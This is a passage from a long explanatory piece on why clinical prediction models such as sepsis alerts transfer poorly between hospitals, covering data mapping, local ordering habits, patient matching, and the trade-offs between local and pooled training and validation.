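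Albu and colleagues recommend using a lab test's result time for a model's inputs. They recommend using the collection time to compute the outcome, because the sample shows the patient's condition at that moment. A hospital that exports only one of these times cannot follow both recommendations.

Some entries, including medication orders from some pharmacies, have a date but no time, so programmers have to assume one, such as noon or the end of the day. In the original Sepsis-3 definition, an antibiotic that follows a culture must come within 72 hours of it. If a doctor orders a culture at 10:00 on Monday and the patient receives the first antibiotic at 8:00 on Thursday, the gap is 70 hours. But if the file has only the antibiotic's date and the programmer assumes the end of Thursday, the gap becomes 86 hours and the patient no longer counts as a sepsis case.

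### Tests that only some hospitals order

Even if hospitals coded their data identically, their records would differ because their staff follow different routines. In *Prediction across healthcare settings*, Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021) studied models that predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted. At one hospital, a calcium test strongly predicted admission because staff ordered it in a routine set for the sickest patients. At another, a height measurement predicted admission because staff measured height almost only in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder. Neither pattern would help predict admission at a hospital with different routines, even if every hospital used the same code for calcium and the same unit for height.

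Sicker patients tend to have more data in their records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A modeller who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore train mostly on the sick. Hospitals collect routine samples early in the morning, so a test at another hour suggests that a clinician was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* cites evidence that the time of an order sometimes predicts death better than the result does.

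A missing value can carry information, but its meaning depends on the hospital. Lactate, for example, is a blood test that doctors use to judge the severity of sepsis. If a hospital orders it only for patients who worry doctors, a missing result suggests that the patient looked well, but if the hospital orders it for everyone, a missing result may mean only that the sample was lost. Filling the gaps with an average value discards this information, but if the modeller leaves them, the model learns the ordering habits of whichever hospitals supplied the most patients.

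### Outcomes that depend on local practice

The outcomes that models are trained to predict have the same weaknesses as the inputs. The Sepsis-3 definition depends on cultures and antibiotics, so a hospital that takes cultures more readily will record more sepsis among similar patients. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a 2026 review, advises researchers to publish the code that computes such labels and to repeat the analysis with a definition that leaves out antibiotics.

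Hospitals that use the same written definition can still produce different labels. Official definitions are long and have many special cases, and Albu and colleagues warn that two programmers working from the same text will produce different versions. Under Safe Harbor, each of the five hospitals would usually compute the sepsis label itself before sharing, so the pooled data could contain five versions of it. Labels based on bedside assessment also depend on which patients staff assess. Staff may check every patient for delirium after surgery but only occasionally check patients on other wards, so most cases on those wards would go unrecorded.

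### Patients with records at several hospitals

The United States has no national patient number. HIPAA called for one in 1996, but Congress has blocked funding for it since the late 1990s, mainly over privacy concerns. Hospitals instead match records by comparing names, birth dates, addresses and similar details, which change and contain errors. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) interviewed hospital executives and found that nearly all had difficulty stating how often their organisations matched patients correctly. It also cited an older estimate that the rate can be as low as 80% even within one facility.

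The effect of unlinked records depends on the outcome being predicted. A sepsis model mostly needs data from the current stay, which a single hospital holds, but a readmission model needs data on whether the patient went back to any hospital. If a patient leaves Hospital A and is admitted to Hospital B a week later, Hospital A's data will show no readmission unless someone links the records. An unmatched patient can also appear in both the training data and the test data, which makes a model look better than it is. Removing names and record numbers to create a limited data set makes matching harder, so the hospitals need to link their records first.

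Software standards have not solved the problem. According to ICF, a consultancy, the national exchange standard includes a patient-matching function but sets no common algorithm, required inputs or threshold. Digital Health Insights reports that under a proposed law, the MATCH IT Act, HHS would define a match rate and ONC would choose a minimum set of personal details for certified software to record. The goal is a match rate of 99.9%, but the bill would not create a national patient number.

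### What shared formats fix and what they lose

Vocabularies such as LOINC and RxNorm standardise the names of individual facts, and SNOMED CT does the same for clinical findings and for answers such as "positive", but none of them shows why a doctor ordered a test. Hospitals can also lose detail if they group precise diagnosis codes into broad categories, so Albu and colleagues suggest keeping both the codes and the categories.

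FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) standardises the messages software uses to send those facts. In the United States, it is used with USCDI, a core data set listing the items that certified record software must make available. US Core specifies how to write each item in FHIR, according to MITRE's *ONC Certification Program*. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* reports that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, and it made the third version of USCDI the baseline from January 1, 2026. ONC's *2026 Standards for Approval* (2026) lets developers move to the sixth version.

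FHIR has fields for a code, a value, a unit and a time, but each hospital has to fill them in correctly. If a laboratory has chosen the wrong LOINC code, it will send that code in a correctly formatted message. FHIR is still useful for running a finished model, because hospitals generally use it to send a patient's current data to the prediction software.

For research on many patients, hospitals can translate their databases into a common data model, a shared set of tables and codes. The best-known general one is OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), which has separate tables for people, drugs, measurements, conditions and so on. A modeller can then run one program on every hospital's copy. OMOP supplies the standard categories, but hospital staff still have to find all the local entries that belong in them. If they overlook the kidney ward's separate catheter records, those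 records will be missing from the translated database, even though it looks complete.

OMOP also serves intensive care poorly. Rojas, Lyons and colleagues (2024) found in *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* that hospitals' OMOP databases often leave out details such as ventilator settings. Doctors and data scientists from eight US health systems therefore designed CLIF, which has 23 tables, including ones for breathing support, dialysis and continuous medication. CLIF keeps the hospital's own name for a test, such as "UCM_LAB HEMOGLOBIN - AUTOMATED", beside the standard category, "Hemoglobin", so researchers can check the translation. The eight systems converted 94,356 admissions from 33 hospitals to CLIF without sharing patient records with one another.

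CLIF can be this detailed because it covers only critical illness, and each site needed substantial data science and intensive care expertise to set it up. The 2024 version had no link to FHIR, so a hospital could not fill the tables through its standard interface. A shared format also does not remove differences in care. A model of death in hospital, trained at one of the eight systems, performed unevenly at the others even though all had converted their data to CLIF. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) similarly write that CLIF did not remove differences among three health systems in patients, treatment, or how often staff measured and documented things.

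### Why expert mapping still beats automatic mapping

Someone has to match each of a hospital's thousands of local codes to a standard one. Software can propose matches by comparing names or by learning which codes tend to occur in similar patients. Burkhart and colleagues say that automatic methods can do substantially worse than specialists. They did not test this, since specialists had mapped all their data, but there are good reasons to expect it.

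The main reason is that an entry often lacks the information needed to code it. To choose a LOINC code for "glucose", a person needs to know whether the sample was blood or urine, which unit the laboratory used, and sometimes which instrument. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson cite studies in which 6% to 19% of laboratory tests could not be coded because the information was incomplete or wrong. A specialist at the hospital can ask the laboratory, and staff may remember a change in a ward's software that would explain a sudden gap in the data. Better language models may reduce this local advantage by reading test names and manuals, but they cannot recover information that was never recorded.

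Specialists also make mistakes, and the mismatched codes that Cholan and colleagues found were in use at well-staffed centres, so software is useful for checking. *Assessing the harmonization of structured electronic health record data to reference terminologies* describes a check that compared the ingredient in each RxNorm code with the drug name in the original record, and each LOINC description with the laboratory's own test name. It covered the 200 most common names of each type so that people could concentrate on the entries that affect the most records.

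### Merging culture results from four centres

*ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) had to deal with most of these problems at once. When a doctor suspects an infection, the laboratory grows bacteria from a sample and tests which antibiotics work against them. The doctor usually has to choose an antibiotic 24 to 72 hours before the results arrive. To predict the results from the patient's record, the team merged 7.5 million test results from Stanford, East Carolina University Health, UT Southwestern in Dallas and Mass General Brigham, each for one organism from one culture tested against one antibiotic.

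The outcome was whether the antibiotic worked. Laboratories do not test every antibiotic on every organism, so each centre supplied rules for inferring some results from others. Inferred results made up 7.1% of the rows at East Carolina and 21.4% at Stanford. Two centres' files of inferred results had also reached the spreadsheet row limit, so an unknown number of results were missing.

The team then kept only the columns that all four centres could supply, which were 610 of the 677 candidates. Temperature, blood pressure and other vital signs were available at three centres but not in Dallas, so the team dropped them for all four. Leaving them blank for Dallas would have been risky, because a model could have used the blanks to recognise Dallas patients and applied that centre's resistance rates to them. Dropping them avoided this risk, but it also removed information that doctors use to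 judge how ill a patient is.

Other differences required their own compromises:

| Difference between the centres | What the team did | What remained uncertain or was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Different names for the same antibiotic | Matched them with a hand-made list | An error could split one drug into two or merge two drugs |
| Different names for the same organism | Left them as the laboratories wrote them | Four of ten organism models had duplicate categories |
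| Sex stored as two unlabelled values at three centres | Inferred which value meant female from the pattern of cultures | Errors would affect comparisons of men and women |
| Neighbourhood deprivation measured differently at Mass General Brigham | Kept the measure | Its values are not directly comparable with the others |
| No shared patient number | Counted patients separately at each centre | Anyone treated at two centres counts as two people |

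Timing caused the most serious error. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones, so one input was the number of days since the patient's last antibiotic. Stanford's file gave the gap between each antibiotic and the culture order only in whole days. A gap of 0 could mean that the patient took an antibiotic earlier that day, or that the doctor ordered the culture first and then started treatment.

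The file listed same-day records first, and the team's program initially kept the first record for each order. As a result, 53.8% of Stanford orders looked as if the patient had just received an antibiotic, and the median gap since the last one was 0 days. When the team removed same-day records and used the most recent remaining record, the median gap rose to 70 days.

In the uncorrected data, antibiotics given for the current infection would have counted as part of the patient's history. Doctors tend to give stronger antibiotics to patients they suspect of carrying resistant bacteria, so a model trained on this data could have used the drug given that day to predict resistance. In practice, a doctor would consult the model before choosing the drug, so this information would not be available yet. The error would also have hidden differences between patients. If treatment began on the day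 of the culture, a patient who had taken antibiotics a week earlier and one who had taken none for a year would both have had a gap of 0.

The design of the models would have made the error worse. To match what doctors know about resistance, the team required that more recent antibiotic use could never raise the predicted chance that a drug would work. Patients with a gap of 0 would therefore have received the lowest predicted chance, or tied for it, among otherwise identical patients, even though many of them may have taken no antibiotic before the culture.

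The correction also removed accurate records, because some patients really had taken an antibiotic earlier that day. Mass General Brigham had exact times and could have identified them, but the team removed its same-day records as well so that the column would mean the same thing at all four centres. If Mass General Brigham had trained a model only on its own patients, it could have kept both those records and its vital signs.

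## The case for training and validating at each hospital

The antibiotic project left out useful data so that one table could fit all four centres. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* that this kind of loss is usual. They say developers who want a model that works everywhere often get mediocre or poor performance at many hospitals when they could have had strong performance at one. They think it is better to apply machine learning to "local data to create local inferences for local patients and clinicians".

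This position is that every hospital should test a model on its own patients and also train it on them. A hospital can accept the first claim and reject the second, for example by testing a vendor's fixed model locally and using it unchanged if it does well.

### Why no model is validated for good

In 2023, Van Calster and colleagues argued that "prediction models are never truly validated", because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

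Patients can differ substantially between hospitals, and so can a model's performance. In a study of models that diagnose ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% at the others. Every model had a higher AUROC at the cancer centres. Another study externally validated a model that predicts death from covid-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but in a new group the figure would probably lie between 23 and 189. A new hospital therefore could not tell from these results whether the model would predict about four times as many deaths as occurred or about half as many.

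Differences in how hospitals collect data can affect a model as much as differences in their patients. Researchers trained a program to find hip fractures on X-rays, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78. When they compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Most of the program's apparent skill came from information about the patient and about how the hospital handled the X-ray, and the second kind of information could be less useful at a hospital that uses its scanners differently. Clinicians also record data differently. In a study of women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on which clinician asked, partly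 because the clinicians disagreed about what counted.

A model's predictions can become less accurate over time even at the hospitals that supplied its training data. Kidney injury models built on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals still had an AUROC of about 0.75 in 2012, but they increasingly overestimated risk as the rate of injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

### How recurring local validation works

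*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, the 2023 paper by Youssef and colleagues, proposes a procedure based on this criticism. It borrows from machine learning operations, the routine software companies use to install, monitor and retrain large numbers of models. The hospital tests and fine-tunes the model before use. If it has no suitable historical records, it can start with the silent period, as one covid-19 project did. After the model goes live, the hospital repeats the tests and retrains the model when its performance drops.

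Youssef and colleagues object that researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, regardless of whether the patients in them resemble those the model will score. They are especially doubtful about models with operational inputs (data about how a hospital delivers care). Such a model "will not (and perhaps should not) generalize to all populations". If a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how. Local tests can also measure things that an outside dataset cannot, such as cost, disruption to staff, and whether alerts lead to useful action. Youssef and colleagues do not say how often a hospital should repeat the tests or how large a drop in performance should trigger retraining.

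Testing a model after it goes live is also difficult because, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, a useful model changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 would deteriorate without extra care. If staff respond and prevent 10 of these cases, only 20 of the flagged patients deteriorate. The measured PPV falls from 30% to 20%, although the alerts were correct and patients benefited. Retraining on these records would lower the predicted risk for similar patients and could remove the alerts that had protected them. For sepsis models, the measured PPV can also be too high, because an alert may prompt staff to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the Sepsis-3 label.

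### Patient mix and the meaning of findings

The reasons a model fails at a new hospital become clearer with some notation. Let x stand for a patient's recorded findings and y for the outcome. The data at any hospital then have two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) describes the mix of patients who arrive, and a prediction model estimates P(y|x), the probability of the outcome for a patient with given findings.

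Sometimes two hospitals differ only in their mix of patients, P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease over ten years from age and diabetes. A diabetes clinic sees far more diabetic patients than a family doctor. But if people of the same age and diabetes status have the same risk wherever they go for care, a model that predicts the right risk for each type of patient will still do so when the proportions change. This holds only if the training data included every type of patient that the new site sees. The AUROC may still fall if the new patients are more alike, but Van Amsterdam argues that such a fall does not by itself justify refitting the model.

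Diagnosis often works differently, because the disease causes the findings. Suppose patients with sepsis look the same at Hospitals A and B, as do patients without it, but sepsis is rarer at B. The probability of sepsis given the findings then follows from Bayes' rule:

logit P(y=1|x) = log[P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] + logit P(y=1)

The first term measures how much more common the findings are in patients with sepsis than in those without it, and it is the same at both hospitals. The second term depends only on the sepsis rate. Moving the model from A to B therefore shifts every patient's logit by the same amount, which is why changing a by −1.3 corrected the model in the earlier example with rates of 7% and 2%. The AUROC does not change, because it depends only on how scores are distributed among patients with the outcome and among those without it.

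To check this theory, van Amsterdam used a published review of 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The theory implies that the AUROC should vary more between sites for models that predict future events than for models that diagnose a present disease. The variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times larger for the predictive models. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the review had no calibration figures to test the other half of the theory.

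The third possibility is that P(y|x) itself changes, so that some findings indicate a different risk at the new hospital. This is called concept shift, and *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists differences in standards of care, follow-up and unmeasured biology among its causes.

Suppose Hospital A orders a lactate test for 200 of its 1,000 patients, the ones who worry the doctors. Of those 200, 40 (20%) develop sepsis, as do 16 of the other 800 (2%). A model whose only input is whether staff ordered the test would assign the two groups risks of 20% and 2%. Hospital B orders the test for everyone, so the model gives all 1,000 patients there a risk of 20%. If 56 of them develop sepsis, recalibration lowers every prediction to 5.6%. That is correct on average, but it does not help staff decide whom to see first. A model trained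 on Hospital B's records could instead use an input that separates high-risk from low-risk patients, such as the lactate result.

| What differs at the new hospital | Effect on the model | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of patients | A correct model stays calibrated, but its AUROC may rise or fall | None, or a new alert threshold |
| The outcome rate, while patients with and without the outcome look the same as before | The AUROC holds, but all risks are too high or too low | Recalibrate by changing a |
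| All inputs have a weaker or stronger effect by the same proportion | The ranking holds, but risks are too extreme or not extreme enough | Recalibrate by changing b |
| Some inputs relate differently to the outcome | The model ranks patients badly | Refit on local records |
| An input is missing or has another meaning | The model receives wrong values | Correct the mapping, or train without the input |

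A sepsis model combines predictors that raise the risk of sepsis, such as age, with predictors that result from it, such as fever, and predictors that reflect a nurse's or doctor's judgement, such as the timing of a blood test. No theorem guarantees that such a model will keep either its calibration or its AUROC at a new hospital, so the hospital has to measure both.

When a model moves to a new hospital, the change in its AUROC or calibration doesn't always show which repair it needs. One way to investigate is to select or weight the outside patients so that they resemble the hospital's target population, then test again. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) did this with a generative model, holding out one hospital at a time. Ordinary external validation showed a drop in performance at four hospitals. After matching, the gap remained most pronounced at one of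 them, which suggests that the model has a real weakness there and that the patient mix doesn't fully explain the drop.

### Developers' mistakes and hospitals' routines

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) traces the problem to 1961, when one of the first computer models for diagnosis failed on data from outside its own hospital. The paper separates the causes that a developer controls from those built into clinical care.

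The developer can prevent overfitting, define variables consistently and avoid information leaks, in which the training data contain facts that would not yet exist when staff need the prediction. For example, a developer may use records from admission to the onset of sepsis for patients who developed it, and whole-stay records for everyone else. A model can then learn that patients who have come off a ventilator and are nearly ready to go home do not have sepsis. Retraining at each hospital would repeat this mistake, and a test on historical records prepared in the same way would miss it. A silent run would be more likely to expose it, because the model can use only what staff have already recorded.

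Another avoidable mistake is to use a model for a question it was not trained to answer. In the 1990s, researchers trained a model on hospitalised pneumonia patients to predict who would survive, hoping to identify those whom doctors could safely send home. Patients with asthma survived more often than others because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The model was right about their survival under usual care, but it could not predict what would happen if they were sent home, and training it on local data would not have solved that problem.

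The causes built into care are harder to remove. Diet, genes and drug exposure vary between populations, so disease rates vary too. Hospitals also differ in which tests they order, when they order them and which machines they use. Lasko and colleagues argue that these routines affect nearly every recorded observation, and that a sufficiently powerful model can infer which hospital a patient came from and use that in its predictions. They compare this to a radiologist wanting to know who ordered an X-ray and why.

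Lasko and colleagues expect that removing every input that behaves differently between sites would discard too much useful information. Technical attempts to make models robust to these differences have had little success so far. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites work in which several leading methods failed to improve the prediction of death across the hospitals in eICU, a US intensive care database. This supports local training, although Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much of the performance lost when a model moves to a new site comes from local routines and how much from avoidable mistakes.

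Lasko and colleagues propose splitting the model in two. Each hospital would train its own process model, which converts its records into estimates of the patient's true condition, and all hospitals would share a disease model, which predicts the outcome from that condition. A team working on eye scans had already done something similar. Its program made the wrong referral recommendation for 5.5% of patients in its own test data and 46% when the scans came from a different type of machine. After the team retrained only the part that identified layers of tissue in the image, the error rate on the new machine fell to 3%. This worked because the researchers knew which intermediate facts mattered and could label them by hand. Electronic records have no equally obvious set of intermediate facts, and in 2023 Lasko and colleagues knew of no full version of their proposal for clinical records. They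 accept that fine-tuning a shared model at each hospital can be practical and effective.

### Hospitals with too few cases

Many hospitals have too few patients to train and test a model locally. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, though its source for this dates from 1992. It concludes that validating a sepsis model separately at each hospital would take too much time and money. Nigam Shah, one of the paper's authors, had also co-written the proposal for recurring local validation.

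The usual reply is that a small hospital can adapt an existing model. Youssef and colleagues write that even a small amount of local data from a short period can help. Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with simulated patients in *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*. They had five existing models from other populations and as few as 200 local patients, about 50 of whom had the outcome. They compared a new model trained only on the local patients, a weighted combination of the five existing models, and a hybrid that also adjusted individual inputs.

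| Method, with 200 local patients | AUROC when populations were alike | AUROC when they differed most |
|---|---|---|
| New local model | 0.681 | 0.760 |
| Combination of existing models | 0.712 | 0.728 |
| Hybrid | 0.707 | 0.769 |

The outside models helped most when the populations were similar. When inputs had very different effects in each population, training on 200 local patients worked better than combining the outside models, and the hybrid did slightly better than either. Training a sepsis model at a small hospital would be harder than in the simulation, where a quarter of the patients had the outcome, far more than the share of hospital patients who develop sepsis.

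Analysts can also use a series of statistical tests to choose how much of a model to change. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, a study of Dutch patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter, used this kind of procedure. It re-estimates individual parameters only if there is enough evidence that they differ in the new population. Otherwise it changes a, or a and b, or leaves the model alone. This guards against overfitting, but in the lung transplant study by Schnellinger and colleagues, the same kind of procedure never did better than simple recalibration.

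These methods reduce the number of cases needed to adapt a model, but a hospital still needs local cases to find out whether the adapted model works. The objection to purely local validation therefore still applies to a hospital that sees only a few cases of sepsis a month.

### Learning a hospital's habits

A locally trained model also learns the habits of local staff, good or bad. Futoma and colleagues give the example of death in intensive care, which often follows a decision to stop treatment. A model that predicts these deaths is therefore largely predicting which patients will have their treatment withdrawn. If a unit stops treating some patients too early, the model will assign similar patients a high risk, and doctors may then treat that risk as a reason to stop.

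The problem is harder to see when local habits determine the outcome label. Suppose staff at one hospital rarely suspect sepsis in older patients who are confused but have no fever. Without a culture order and antibiotics, these patients never meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The model learns that they are at low risk, and it passes a local test because the test uses the same labels.

Futoma and colleagues respond that information about local practice is often highly predictive, and that a model that ignores it will be less accurate. They imagine a large hospital that has a programme to control antibiotic use and a model for a contagious infection that helps staff prevent outbreaks. The model fails at a rural partner hospital without such a programme, but that is no reason for the large hospital to stop using it. The large hospital would need to update the model if it ended its antibiotic programme.

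This reply is convincing when the habit concerns how staff order tests or record findings, since the aim is to predict what will happen at that hospital. It does not apply to habits that hide cases or cause avoidable deaths. Training on several hospitals' records would not necessarily remove their influence, because the combined data contain every hospital's habits, but it would let researchers see where one hospital's results look unusual. A hospital working alone could ask clinicians to review the charts of patients the model scored as low risk, including some without a sepsis label.

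### Hundreds of versions of one model

If every hospital adapts its own copy, a regulator or researcher can no longer judge the model by studying one version. Swaminathan and colleagues add that local recalibration can hide the reason a model failed. They describe a model of cancer recurrence from Hospital A that predicts badly at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. Hospital B recalibrates the model, and it appears to work. But if Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading method, the original model would soon be the better choice. If Hospital B is the only one that grades tumours its way, the recalibrated version would be worse almost everywhere else.

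Some argue that investigators should first find out why the predictions are wrong, because the answer may help many hospitals. In one prostate cancer study, family history had a stronger link to cancer in ordinary clinical records than in research data. Researchers had asked every participant about relatives, while doctors tended to note only striking cases, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative. Any hospital can use that finding without collecting more data. "Local" is also a vague term, because patients in two parts of New York City may differ more than patients in New York state and Nebraska do.

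Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration once someone has investigated the cause, so the disagreement is partly about which step should come first. To limit the confusion, Futoma and colleagues suggest that hospitals share the method for preparing data and for training, testing and monitoring a model, even if they can't share the model itself. An inspector could then examine one method and compare its results across hospitals, though the comparison would be fair only if the hospitals also computed the outcome in the same way.

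### Agreement with local clinicians

A model may score well in a local test because it repeats what doctors already suspect. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The inputs were basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus the first day's billing charges, which list what staff ordered and did but not test results or vital signs. They compared these models with published ones trained on full records from two hospitals.

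| Outcome | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The two sets of models used different patients, so the gaps are only approximate. Still, clinicians' actions alone provided most of the predictive information. The same may apply to sepsis alerts. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspects that some of the data used by Epic's sepsis model reflect doctors' suspicion that a patient has sepsis.

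External validation has the same weakness, since doctors elsewhere also order tests for patients who worry them. In a local test, however, the hospital can choose which predictions to count. During the silent period, it can limit scoring to predictions the model made before anyone ordered a culture or gave an antibiotic, which shows whether an alert would have told staff anything new. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also propose that a model should outperform one trained only on clinicians' actions before its developers claim that it can guide decisions about individual patients.

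## The case for training on many hospitals' records

A hospital that trains its own model can use only the records of patients it has treated. That may be enough for sepsis at a large health system, but many useful predictions concern outcomes or groups of patients that a single hospital rarely sees. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, argue that models perform worse when each hospital develops its own, and call for research into safe ways of sharing records.

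### Too few cases at one hospital

Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, simulated training a model on too few patients. They started from a 10-parameter formula for the risk of complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The formula had an AUROC of 0.76, and they treated it as the truth. They then repeatedly drew a small sample of patients, fitted a new model to it and tested that model on 100,000 other patients.

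With samples of 75 patients, about 51 of whom had complications, logistic regression reached an average AUROC of 0.68. Its predictions were also far too extreme, and recalibrating them would have required a slope (b) of about 0.45, where 1 means no correction. With samples of 456 patients, about 310 of whom had complications, the average AUROC was 0.75, almost as high as the true formula's.

Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model behind Epic's newer sepsis score, averaged only 0.67 with the larger samples. The simulation favoured logistic regression because the true formula was a logistic regression and the trees were unusually deep. Still, flexible models generally need more data than simple ones, and hospital models often have far more than 10 parameters.

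Even 310 cases can take a long time to collect. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals would need about 17 months to see that many cases of sepsis. If an outcome affects one admission in 10,000, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would need 155 years to see 310 cases. A thousand such hospitals together would need about two months.

### Diluting one hospital's habits

Combining records also changes what a model learns from each input. In the earlier lactate example, sepsis developed in 20% of the patients Hospital A tested and 2% of those it did not, while Hospital B tested everyone. In the combined records, sepsis developed in 96 of the 1,200 tested patients (8%) and 16 of the 800 untested ones (2%).

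In Hospital A's records, patients with a test order had ten times the risk of those without one, but in the combined records they had four times the risk. A model trained on both hospitals will therefore rely less on test orders and more on inputs that predict risk at both, such as the lactate result. This makes its predictions worse at Hospital A, where a test order did identify patients with a 20% risk. The modeller could add an input for the hospital each patient attended so that the model can learn both patterns, but that input would not show which pattern applies at a third hospital.

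In *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development* (2023), Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues tested the effect of training on more varied data without adding patients. They trained one model on 6,000 emergency patients from a hospital in Amsterdam and another on 3,000 from that hospital and 3,000 from a second Dutch hospital. The mixed model was slightly better at predicting which blood cultures would be positive in Boston (an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.739), but its calibration was worse. The researchers warn that combining data from very different hospitals may make it harder to find the predictors those hospitals share.

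### Hospitals that need a model from elsewhere

A new hospital has no past patient records to train a model on, and a small one may have too few cases and no one to train a model. Schinkel and colleagues point out that small hospitals may lack the resources even to recalibrate a model, so a model that works reasonably well without adjustment is especially valuable to them.

Burkhart and colleagues suggest that such hospitals start with a model trained at several health systems and rely more on local training as their own records accumulate. In their experiments on intensive care patients, local models became competitive after about 3,000 stays. A five-bed unit that was always full, with an average stay of four days, would need more than six years to reach that number.

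A shared model is also easier to inspect than hundreds of local versions. Reviewers can check its inputs for information leaks once, and researchers can compare its performance across hospitals knowing that any difference comes from the hospitals or their data. When someone finds a fault, the developer can correct it for everyone, but until then it affects every hospital. Central reviewers cannot check what each hospital adds, such as its code mappings and alert threshold, so a shared model still needs local validation.

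### Collections that already exist

Several large collections of records already exist, and they differ greatly in who may use them.

| Collection | Records | Who can train models on them |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | One Boston hospital, 2008 to 2022 | Anyone who completes the required training and signs a data use agreement |
| eICU | 200,859 stays in US intensive care units | The same |
| CLIF | 94,356 critical care admissions to 33 hospitals | Each health system on its own records, or several together by agreement |
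| Cosmos | 310 million patients from 2,334 hospitals | Epic, and approved researchers at contributing health systems |

MIMIC is the easiest to use, but it comes from a single hospital, so researchers who want variety have to combine it with other data. Burkhart and colleagues did this in 2026, training models on MIMIC and the records of two Chicago health systems. The eICU database covers many hospitals, but its records date from 2014 and 2015, before the Sepsis-3 definition existed. Researchers also drop many of its small hospitals when they prepare the data. Johnson and colleagues excluded hospitals with fewer than 500 stays, along with some other records, which left 50,106 stays at 46 hospitals.

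Cosmos is by far the largest. Epic assembles it from the records of health systems that use its software, and Epic's *Cosmos* website also lists about 51,900 clinics. Each health system signs one agreement with Epic, maps its own codes to fixed standards, and lets the software send a limited data set automatically. The single agreement replaces the separate ones that hospitals would otherwise have to negotiate with one another.

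Epic also links each patient's records across the contributing health systems, so the combined record includes readmissions to any of their hospitals but not care at hospitals outside Cosmos.

According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, researchers cannot buy access to Cosmos and must be affiliated with a contributing organisation and approved by it. According to UC Davis Health's *Epic Cosmos*, researchers at that California university hospital must take a two-day Epic course, which costs about $800, before they can analyse individual patients' records. The records cannot leave Epic's system, and Epic staff check every file of summary results before a researcher can take it out.

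### Models trained on Cosmos

Epic's researchers and their colleagues have used Cosmos to train a family of models now called Curiosity. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which learned from the records of 118 million patients. The model treats a patient's record as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and the passing of time, and learns to predict the next one. To estimate the risk of readmission, it generates many possible futures for the patient and counts how many include a readmission within 30 days.

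The researchers tested the general model on 78 prediction tasks against models trained separately for each one, and it generally matched or beat them. For readmission, its AUROC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best separate model. This is evidence that one general model can replace many specialised ones, but the study did not include models trained at individual hospitals, so it does not show that pooled training beats local training.

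*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 4.3 billion parameters, which became available in August 2026. The data cover 191 million patients, including 49 million children. The model's AUROC for adult readmission was 0.799.

A model of Curiosity's size needs pooled records. The researchers found that initial training used computing power most efficiently with about 75 tokens (the units a record is divided into) for each parameter. The average patient's record has about 1,685 tokens, so a health system with a million patients has about 1.7 billion, enough for a model with about 22 million parameters, or half a percent of Curiosity's size. This argument applies to large generative models, not to a regression with 20 inputs, which needs far less data.

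Curiosity is poorly suited to sepsis alerts, however. Its only vital signs are blood pressure, height, weight and body mass index, with at most one value of each every six hours, so it lacks heart rate and temperature. Its data also don't show when patients actually received a drug. Even with 191 million patients, some outcomes were too rare to evaluate. The researchers did not test predictions of asthma or sickle cell crisis in children under two.

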